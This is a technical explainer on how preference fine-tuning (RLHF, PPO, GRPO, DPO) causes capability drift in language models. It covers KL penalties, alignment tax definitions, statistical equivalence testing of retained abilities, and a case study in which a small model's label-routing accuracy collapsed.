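# Limiting capability drift during preference fine-tuning of language models

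## How preference fine-tuning changes a model and what can be lost

Preference fine-tuning is a training stage that moves a language model towards responses that people, or another model standing in for them, prefer. It can also weaken existing abilities, such as translation or reading comprehension, and in models that read images it can make answers depend less on the image. Capability drift means any change, usually a loss, in abilities that the training did not target. When a new assistant is friendlier than its predecessor but worse at translation, its developer often does not know about the loss.

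### From text prediction to preferences

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model has a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model filled in George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

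The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model on them. They use the same next-token loss as before, usually counting only the response tokens. This mostly teaches the model the question-and-answer format. For example, a base model asked for the capital of France may produce more questions about capitals, but after supervised fine-tuning it answers Paris.

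Preference fine-tuning comes next. In a prompt from Lambert's book, someone is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One response bluntly tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress, suggests a single run-through and recommends picking one or two points for the audience to remember. Neither is wrong, but a labeller who ranks the second above the first provides a contrast between a better response and a worse one, which a single demonstration cannot provide.

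*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for much of the later work. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, had contractors rank four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the team named the resulting models InstructGPT. For the largest model, the supervised and reinforcement learning stages together used under 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, yet labellers preferred its outputs to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. A small amount of training after pretraining can therefore change a model's behaviour substantially, which is also why it can do damage.

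Recipes have grown since then. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, uses about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a short stage of verifiable-reward RL, in which a program checks whether the model's answer to, for example, a maths problem is right. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. Preference fine-tuning is therefore now one stage among several, and much of the recent evidence on forgetting comes from the neighbouring stages, supervised fine-tuning and verifiable-reward RL. Results from one stage may not carry over to another.

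### The reward model and the objective

Rankings of old responses cannot score a new one. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a language model whose final layer returns a single number in place of a next token. Let $y_w$ be the response that the labeller preferred for prompt $x$, and $y_l$ the other. The predicted probability of that choice is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

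and training adjusts the scores $r$ to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent chance, which happens to be about the rate at which the InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other. The reward is thus a noisy stand-in for what people want. Chasing it too hard leads to over-optimisation, training past the point at which a higher score still means a better model.

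The usual guard is a reference model: a frozen copy of the model, normally taken just before preference fine-tuning. The model under training goes by the name of the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ under weights $\theta$. Any change in this distribution relative to the reference model counts as drift, and KL divergence measures its size:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

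The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose, unrealistically, that the panicking speaker could receive only the two responses above, and that the reference model produces each half the time. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero, and a policy that gives the warm response 90 percent of the time has a divergence of $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats.

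The standard objective is the expected reward minus this divergence, weighted by a coefficient β:

$$J(\theta) = \bar r(\theta) - \beta\, \bar K(\theta)$$

Here $\bar r(\theta)$ is the average reward of the policy's responses to the training prompts, and $\bar K(\theta)$ is the policy's average divergence from the reference model on those prompts. Training looks for the weights that make $J$ as large as possible. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. For a given reward and β, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the warm response scores 0.22 higher than the blunt one, a β of 0.1 shifts the even split between them to roughly 90 to 10, while a β of 1 leaves it near 55 to 45.

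### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Most work on this objective uses one of three algorithms. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the policy generates responses and the reward model scores them. Another network estimates the expected score, and the update makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and the others less likely. PPO also clips the update, so that a single step gains nothing from moving token probabilities far from their values when the responses were sampled. Clipping limits each step but not their total, so a long run can still move the policy far from the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added the KL penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation.

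GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the network that estimates expected rewards. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. If four responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the update makes the first two less likely and the last two more likely. Much RL with verifiable rewards uses GRPO or a close variant.

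DPO (direct preference optimization) needs neither fresh samples nor a separate reward model. As Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, summarise it, the method treats the policy itself as an implicit reward model and trains directly on chosen and rejected pairs. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

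so the reference model and β are still there, inside the loss. Since only the difference between the two terms counts, the loss can fall while both responses become less likely, provided that the rejected one falls further. The probability then goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data, which no labeller has looked at.

### Why training on some prompts changes the answers to others

All three algorithms train the model on a limited set of prompts. The InstructGPT prompts were over 96 percent English and were largely open-ended writing requests. The model uses the same weights to write stories, translate text and write Python functions, so an update meant to improve one of these abilities can also change the others.

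A little calculus makes this precise. Write $g_{\mathrm{new}}$ for the gradient of the new training loss and $g_{\mathrm{old}}$ for the gradient of the loss on some older ability. One training step moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\mathrm{new}}$, where η is the learning rate, and to a first approximation the old loss becomes

$$L_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\mathrm{new}}) \approx L_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta) - \eta\, \langle g_{\mathrm{old}}, g_{\mathrm{new}} \rangle$$

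Preference training also improves an old ability if its gradient points in broadly the same direction as the old task's gradient, but makes it worse if the two conflict. Nothing in the objective directly prevents this loss, because it contains no term for the old task. The KL penalty helps only indirectly, since it applies to the training prompts, and a policy can stay close to the reference model on those while moving further from it on others.

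*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this first-order expansion to explain why safety training, by supervised fine-tuning or DPO, reduces general ability. It presents interference as one cause among several. Poorly chosen data, a badly specified objective, miscalibrated refusals, optimiser settings and overly sensitive benchmarks can also lower scores.

Spillover often helps. InstructGPT followed instructions about code and in languages other than English, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. It also often replied in English to people writing in other languages, which is probably an unwanted effect of the same generalisation. Narrow training doesn't always damage other capabilities. Lambert notes that the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 used only maths prompts and kept performance across a broad set of tasks, though the run was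 short and used verifiable rewards rather than preferences.

### Drift, loss and suppression

People tend to conflate three things when they say that fine-tuning has made a model worse: its outputs may have changed, it may have lost an ability, or it may still have the ability but in a form that is harder to elicit, which is called suppression. The warm reply to the panicking speaker is only a change in outputs, which the training was meant to produce.

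A suppressed ability is easy to mistake for a lost one, because both lower a model's score. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues placed a 4,600-word prompt, made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, before Python coding problems. Their smaller models then solved markedly fewer problems, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters solved more. The prompt changed no weights, so the smaller models cannot have lost the ability to write the code. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly at every size, but formatting details changed the scores much more. A drop of a few points after fine-tuning could likewise come from suppression or formatting rather than lost ability.

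Preference training can plausibly do something similar through the weights. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, listing several possible answers even when the context made one fairly clear. They suspected that labellers, whose instructions favoured humility, had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same. A benchmark that requires one answer would score such a reply as a failure, even if the model could have answered correctly under another prompt.

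Researchers disagree about how much of post-training works at this level. Lambert describes post-training as largely elicitation, drawing out what pretraining put in. He cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 after a change almost entirely in post-training. If better post-training can raise scores that much with the same base, worse post-training can presumably lower them without erasing anything. But Lambert limits the elicitation view to lighter recipes and thinks it fits badly where reinforcement learning takes a large share of the computation. Ulurmak and Kurban, reviewing work on refusals and other trained behaviour, find evidence in selected models that fine-tuning alters behaviour more readily than underlying knowledge, but they do not take this to show that core reasoning is always untouched.

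Whether an ability is suppressed or lost affects how to recover it. A better prompt, a few worked examples or brief retraining may bring back a suppressed ability, while a lost one has to be learned again. If a prompt restores the old score, the ability was still there, but if no prompt does, the ability may be gone or the right prompt may not have been found.

### What "alignment tax" has meant

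The losses from preference fine-tuning are usually called the alignment tax, a term that was in use before it was applied to benchmark scores. The entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site, lists a 2017 piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky on added development time and a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano. In this older sense, the tax is everything extra that developers put in or give up to make a system aligned. In the Alignment Forum's entry, markovial and Dakara include developer time and computation as well as lost performance.

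Askell and colleagues were early to apply the phrase "alignment tax" to language models, in December 2021, but they measured the effects of their prompt and of a method for training the prompt's effect into the weights, not the effects of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues connected the term to RLHF in March 2022, when InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. They worried that if aligned models are less capable, people have a reason to use unaligned ones. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) treated the tax simply as forgetting. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) defined it as better preference scores accompanied by worse performance on other language tasks, a definition that had become common by then.

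That is the history. In 2026 the term is both more exact and looser. Sun and colleagues write it as a subtraction,

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}; D_{\mathrm{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}; D_{\mathrm{eval}})$$

where Φ is the score on a general set of evaluations $D_{\mathrm{eval}}$, before and after safety training. The formula makes it plain that the size of the tax depends on the choice of tests and on which model counts as "before". Sun and colleagues define that model as the pretrained one, but in their experiments they start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning. Ouyang and colleagues compared against GPT-3 itself. Figures from different papers are therefore hard to set side by side. Ulurmak and Kurban use the term for a whole family of trade-offs and recommend measuring safety, preference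 and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss must occur. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) stretches it further, to the side effects that training a model on one value has on its other values; across four models, interventions with similar gains on the target value had quite different side effects. Capability drift is narrower than that, since it concerns abilities, and broader than the tax on any one benchmark.

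### Where drift can be limited

Developers can limit or reverse drift through the training objective, the weights, the training data, or the finished model. In the objective, β and other penalties hold the policy near the reference model. Developers can also restrict which weights change or in which directions. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, does this by freezing the original weights and training a small matrix product that is added to them. Practitioners widely credit it with limiting drift, but the evidence is mixed. With the training data, developers can choose the prompts, sample responses from the current model, and use replay, which mixes older training data into the new. Sun and colleagues point out that KL penalties and replay are both soft constraints, which discourage harmful updates without removing the part of an update that interferes with old abilities. After training, developers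 can select an earlier checkpoint, average the new weights with the old ones, or train the model again on the abilities it lost.

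## Deciding which abilities to keep and measuring whether they were kept

A method for limiting drift is of little use unless developers can tell whether it worked. They need to choose the tests before training, because if they choose afterwards, they can too easily pick the ones with good results.

### What to settle before training

1. List the abilities that users depend on. For a general assistant these might include translation, reading comprehension and coding, and a model that reads images also needs tests of whether it uses the image. Dull abilities belong on the list too, such as returning exactly one label from a fixed set, which other software may rely on.
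2. For each ability, find a test that the preference data do not cover. A test that resembles the training prompts mostly measures what training taught. Tests that the model finds too easy are also a poor choice, since an ability can weaken a good deal before the score moves. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores bunched together.
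3. Score the reference model with the prompts, sampling settings and scoring code that will serve after training, then score it again. Any difference between the two runs is noise, and a later change has to exceed it to mean anything. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind.
4. Decide, ability by ability, how large a loss would be unacceptable. No statistic can supply this number. A 5-point loss in routing customer requests sends one more request in twenty to the wrong place, which one business could live with and another could not.
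5. Work out how many test items and training runs it takes to rule out a loss of that size.
6. Write down what will follow from each result, such as release or retraining with a larger β, and date the note.

Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Results from small tests can be misleading. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, describes a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the evaluation grew to 500 samples.

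### Why "no significant difference" does not show that an ability survived

An ordinary significance test assumes that training changed nothing unless the data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption. A small test set rarely provides such evidence, so using too few items is the easiest way to get a result of "no significant difference". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that shrinking a model so that it costs less to run loses almost nothing.

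Suppose that a model scores 80 percent on 160 items both before and after preference fine-tuning. The standard error of one such score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{160}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. Even if the score before training were exact, the 90 percent confidence interval for the change would run from −5.2 to +5.2 points, so one run cannot rule out a 5-point loss. The earlier score has an error of its own, and if the two errors are independent the interval widens to about 7.4 points either way.

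But both models answered the same questions, so they can be compared question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this comparison, which usually narrows the interval. If eight answers went from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, the standard error of the change is $\sqrt{16}/160$, or 2.5 points, and the interval shrinks to 4.1 points either way. With sixteen changes in each direction, the interval is 5.8 points either way, which is too wide again.

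An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer picks a margin $m$, assumes that the true change Δ is at least that large, and looks for evidence that it is smaller:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge m \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < m$$

The usual way to show that a score changed by less than a margin $m$ is TOST (two one-sided tests), which checks separately that the loss and the gain are each smaller than $m$. With each test at the 5 percent level, the model passes exactly when the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies between $-m$ and $m$. A developer who cares only about losses can check just that the lower end is above $-m$. Having less data widens the interval, which makes it harder to show that the ability survived.

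This requires a larger test. At 80 percent accuracy and a 5-point margin, the test needs about 1,100 items to give an unchanged model an 80 percent chance of passing, if the two scores are independent. If the scores are compared question by question and one answer in ten changes, about 340 items are enough. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does a related calculation of how many items are needed to detect a given gap, and it can account for items that are easy or hard for both models.

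Two results show that an ordinary significance test and an equivalence test can lead to different conclusions. *MoE-Sieve* (Manzoni, 2026) compared a less resource-intensive form of LoRA with the standard one in supervised fine-tuning, using eight random seeds. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, the mean difference was only 0.30 points and was not significant (p = 0.77). But results varied so much across seeds that the interval ran from −2.04 to +2.64, and the equivalence test did not establish equivalence within a 2-point margin. The opposite happened in *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean. Four models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well inside the 10-point margin.

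These calculations assume that the standard errors are accurate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. One common mistake is to count several samples or paraphrases of one question as separate questions. Another is to test twenty abilities and report only the one that changed. *evalci* corrects for the full set of comparisons. A claim that every ability passed needs no such correction, because each extra test can only make the claim harder to support.

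### A study of one small model

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, followed most of these steps. The study used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and concerned the reports that US companies file with their financial regulator. Yuan first used supervised fine-tuning on 862 examples to produce the reference model. Preference training then updated 0.034 percent of the parameters, using a rank-8 LoRA adapter on 8 of the 32 layers.

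Yuan used the DPO loss with two changes. Yuan averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of each response, so that length alone could not separate long responses from short ones, and added half the ordinary next-token loss on the chosen response as a retention term, to help keep that response from becoming less likely. Of the 647 preference pairs, 447 paired a detailed analysis with a shortened copy without its figures and dates, and 200 paired a correct tool call with a call to the wrong tool. Yuan held back 98 of the pairs and trained on the rest.

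Each of the three tests had 160 items. In extraction, the model returns a company's stock ticker, a section of the filing and the filing date. In tool calling, it writes a function name and arguments in JSON, a structured text format. In routing, it returns one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE. The preference data covered only tool calls. Yuan set a margin of 5 points and ran the training with eight seeds. A task passed only if the 90 percent intervals across seeds and across items both lay within the margin, and the results for at least seven of the eight seeds did too.

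| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) | Interval across seeds | Interval across items | Seeds within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

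Extraction passed, but tool calls narrowly failed because the model repeatedly got the same few items wrong. Across the eight seeds there were 45 losses and no gains, and five items accounted for 28 of the losses. In 35 of the 45 losses, the model called the right tool with the wrong ticker.

Routing accuracy fell by 30 points, nearly 9 of them within the first 20 of 180 training steps. Partway through, about a fifth of the outputs were not valid labels, as the model had begun to generate new ones such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. By the end, that share had roughly halved, but the share of outputs with valid but wrong labels had risen from 15 percent at step 20 to 26 percent. Final accuracy ranged from 49 to 77 percent across seeds, so a developer who ran training only once could have seen a loss as small as 17 points or as large as 45.

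Yuan suggests that routing was damaged because a bare label is the format least like the long prose that dominated the preference data. That is plausible, but three tasks are too few to separate the effect of format from that of difficulty or subject matter. Extraction may have benefited from overlap with the preference data, since at least 81 of its 160 items shared a company and section with the source of some preference pair. During training, at least 96 percent of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected responses came from rejected ones becoming less likely, while the likelihood of chosen ones stayed about the same. Yuan does not conclude that this caused the damage, because there was no comparison run without the retention term.

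The study tested only one 4-billion-parameter model, with a small adapter and synthetic preferences that were easy to tell apart. It included no safety tasks or full fine-tuning, and the 5-point margin was Yuan's own judgement. Yuan fixed the plan after pilot runs on two of the eight seeds, and nobody independently timestamped it, but the verdicts are the same on the six new seeds. The routing loss is too large for these caveats to explain, but its size is weak evidence of how much other models would lose.

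### When the scorer is at fault

In Yuan's pilot runs, extraction appeared to collapse midway through training because the model had started to write "1" instead of the expected "Item 1", and the scorer required an exact match. Yuan then wrote a scoring rule that ignores this difference and froze it before the main runs. Midway through the main runs, average accuracy was 0.616 under exact matching and 0.988 under the new rule.

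Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found a similar problem in models trained on code. OpenCodeReasoner, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked coding solutions, sometimes answered multiple-choice questions with the number in an option instead of the option's letter. Other models put the answer inside Python code. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that their figures for such models depend heavily on how the scoring code extracts answers.

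A lenient scorer is not always appropriate, however. If another program reads the output and accepts only "Item 1", "1" is a real failure for the user, even though the model found the right section. It is safer to count four outcomes separately, as Yuan did: outputs the scorer cannot read, exact matches, matches after normalising the format, and wrong answers. A rise in format errors suggests the ability is only suppressed, while a rise in wrong answers is more worrying.

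### What the other measures miss

Accuracy tests are slow, and each covers one ability, so developers also track faster measures. KL divergence on the training prompts takes almost no extra computation, because many training runs calculate it anyway, but it doesn't cover prompts outside the training set. Measuring KL on unrelated prompts covers some of these, and researchers also use KL to predict forgetting. Neither measure distinguishes changes that matter from changes that don't. Suppose a 100-token answer contains one important number, and fine-tuning moves the model from 90 percent on the right number to 90 percent on a single wrong one, leaving the other 99 tokens unchanged. The divergence at that token is $0.8 \ln 9$, or 1.76 nats, but the average over the answer is under 0.02 nats per token. In Yuan's experiment, the final divergence on extraction was 0.082 nats per token, more than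 four times as much, yet the model kept its extraction ability. Yuan did not measure KL on routing, and the KL on extraction would not have predicted what happened to routing.

The probability of the correct answer is closer to what developers care about, but it does not fall in proportion to accuracy. Log-probability fell by 1.04 nats per token on tool calls, where accuracy dropped 3.5 points, and by 1.47 on routing, where accuracy dropped 30 points. Yuan guesses that the fixed structure of a tool call keeps the correct answer the most likely one even when its probability drops.

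The distance between the old and new weights is an even cruder measure, because it ignores the direction of the update, which determines whether an old ability improves or declines. The number of weights trained is no better, since training 0.034 percent of the weights was enough to wreck routing.

Benchmark averages can also hide how individual abilities changed. The mean change over Yuan's three tasks is −11.4 points, which does not reflect the change on any one of them. An average over the questions within one benchmark has the same weakness, because learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. Harmon and colleagues therefore count losses (right before, wrong after) and gains (wrong before, right after) separately. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks, mostly before and after instruction tuning or training on reasoning. Forgetting was usually low to moderate,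 but it was worse on questions about culture and general knowledge, while maths and logic often improved.

On multiple-choice tests some of the apparent losses are lucky guesses that did not repeat. Let $F$ be the share of items lost, $k$ the number of options, and $\bar a$ the accuracy before or after. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the luck:

$$F_{\mathrm{true}} = \max\!\left(F - \frac{1-\bar a_{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\mathrm{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

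If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 percent and the model now misses 10 percent of the items after previously getting them right, the formula subtracts 2 points for lucky guesses. The paper's own example subtracts about 4, which does not follow from the formula. The 2-point correction is probably too small, because the formula uses the model's new overall error rate of 30 percent, whereas a model that guesses both times gets the second guess wrong 75 percent of the time. Using 75 percent, luck could account for as much as 5 points.

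Sampling several answers to each problem gives a finer picture than scoring a single answer. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an image-reading model with verifiable-reward RL. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems that the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. They also retested training problems on which every sampled answer had been right, and found at least one wrong answer in 21 percent of 1,275 checks. Some of that is surely chance. If a model solves a problem 95 percent of the time, then with eight samples, their default, it will fail to repeat a perfect score about one time in three even if it has forgotten nothing. This is another reason to test the reference model twice.

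### What six algorithms do inside the model

Damage might appear in a model's internal representations, the vectors it computes between input and output, before it appears on any benchmark. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares six preference algorithms on three small models, using LoRA and versions of one preference dataset. Besides PPO, DPO and GRPO, it covers SimPO, which resembles DPO without a reference model; ORPO, which adds a preference penalty to supervised fine-tuning; and KTO, which learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable.

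They mainly used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a response was preferred or rejected from the vectors at one layer. They trained probes on every layer and reported the best. They also measured chat quality on MT-Bench, where another language model scores the answers out of 10.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B: probe (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: chat | Qwen3-4B: probe (%) | Qwen3-4B: chat | SmolLM3-3B: probe (%) | SmolLM3-3B: chat |
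|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 6.33 | 89.0 | 7.35 | 76.6 | 4.84 |
| PPO | 84.7 | 6.23 | 89.0 | 7.37 | 76.6 | 4.94 |
| SimPO | 84.6 | 6.62 | 89.1 | 7.33 | 76.6 | 4.59 |
| DPO | 80.3 | 6.45 | 84.7 | 7.39 | 76.7 | 4.70 |
| ORPO | 78.6 | 2.12 | 85.4 | 5.41 | 76.9 | 4.70 |
| GRPO | 94.6 | 6.36 | 94.8 | 7.35 | 81.8 | 4.69 |
| KTO | 95.8 | 6.31 | 97.0 | 7.28 | 92.2 | 4.70 |

The probes separated the responses about as well after PPO and SimPO as before, better after GRPO and KTO, and worse after DPO and ORPO on two of the three models. To see how these changes arose, Sinha and colleagues trained another network to split the vectors of the original and fine-tuned models into a shared set of features. All six algorithms kept most of the original features, but DPO tended to rotate them into new directions and ORPO tended to weaken them. These feature results are less certain than the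 probe results because around 95 percent of the network's features were inactive by the end of its training.

The probe was a poor indicator of lost ability. On Llama, DPO lowered probe accuracy by 4 points while the chat score rose slightly, and KTO raised it by 11 points while the chat score did not change. ORPO's probe result was only a little worse than DPO's, but its chat score collapsed. The probe measures how easily a classifier can read preferences from the vectors, not whether the model can still write code or translate.

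The comparison also does not show that the algorithms themselves caused the differences. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, which might explain much of its collapse. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, while PPO had one. The probes used responses from each algorithm's own version of the dataset, so KTO's lead may come partly from its data. Sinha and colleagues attribute that lead to KTO's heavier penalty on undesirable responses, but the settings they list weight desirable and undesirable responses equally.

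## Penalising divergence from the starting model

Developers can first limit drift through the training objective. The KL penalty subtracts β units of reward for every nat of divergence from the reference model. With a β of 0.1, one more nat of divergence increases the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.1.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

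$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\, r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

Lambert derives the policy that maximises it. The derivation starts from a candidate,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$, and substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

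$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the weights before normalising are 0.5, 0.3$e$ and 0.2$e^2$, or 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each weight by the sum, 2.79, gives the third row below.

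| β | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 33 | 32 | 35 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 18 | 29 | 53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, and a response that the reference model never gives still has zero probability. These results assume that training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. A real network shares its weights across prompts and reaches the optimum only approximately.

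### How DPO contains the same penalty

DPO rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the term β ln $Z$, which is the same for every response to a prompt, cancels out. The DPO loss therefore uses the policy's own log-ratios, scaled by β, in place of reward-model scores. In the example at β = 0.5, the log-ratios of C and A are 1.39 and −2.61. Multiplying their difference of 4 by β gives 2, which is the gap between the two rewards.

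Lambert's description of the KL divergence in DPO as static and set explicitly by β holds for the ideal solution, but training on finite data doesn't guarantee that the policy will match that solution. A reward gap of 2 means that labellers prefer response C to response A 88 percent of the time. If the dataset reflected that split, the loss would be lowest at a gap of 2. But a typical dataset labels each pair only once, so C appears to win every time and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. β affects how quickly the loss flattens but doesn't limit the gap.

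The DPO loss also depends only on the responses in the data. Suppose the data contain just one pair, with C preferred to A, and training moves the policy to 0.02 percent on A, 2 percent on C and nearly 98 percent on B. C is now ten times less likely than it was under the reference model. Yet the loss at β = 0.5 is 0.06, lower than the 0.13 of the ideal policy, because A's probability has fallen much further than C's. Researchers call this drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement.

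How much harm displacement does depends on where the probability goes. Yuan cites Razin and colleagues, who found that displacement was catastrophic only when probability moved to responses with the opposite meaning. Yuan also cites Ren and Sutherland, who found that pushing down rejected responses tends to concentrate probability on whichever token was already most likely. Lambert thinks the practical impact is not well known.

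Yuan's experiment on company filings shows how little β can restrain a DPO run. With β at 0.5, the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 14 nats per token, making the average rejected token roughly a million times less likely relative to the reference model. That run trained with weights compressed to 4 bits. Measured on uncompressed weights, the gap was nearer 6 nats, still a factor of about 400. IPO, a DPO variant, uses a squared loss that bounds the gap.

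### Forward and reverse KL

The standard penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the reverse KL. It averages over the policy's own responses, so it is large when the policy often gives responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$, averages over the reference model's responses and is large when the policy has stopped giving some of them.

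The choice between reverse and forward KL affects how well the model retains its capabilities. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by either of two methods, half the time each, and training reduces one method's share to 0.1 percent. The reverse KL is then about 0.69 nats, close to its maximum of ln 2, which it reaches if the method disappears entirely. The forward KL is about 2.8 nats and grows without limit as the method's share approaches zero.

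The forward and reverse penalties also have different optimal policies. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the optimal policy under a forward penalty as $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the worthless response A has a probability of 12 percent under this policy, compared with 4 percent under the reverse penalty. A forward penalty is therefore better at preserving the starting model's responses, including bad ones.

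### Estimating the divergence from samples

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training code estimates the KL from the tokens that the policy samples. Three common estimators use the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at each sampled token. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward, as in PPO-based RLHF, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as in GRPO.

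| Estimator | Value | Average equals the reverse KL? | Effect in the reward | Effect in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | ln ρ | Yes | Correct gradient | No pull towards the reference model, only noise |
| K2 | ½(ln ρ)² | No, but close when drift is small | Little tested | Correct gradient for each token |
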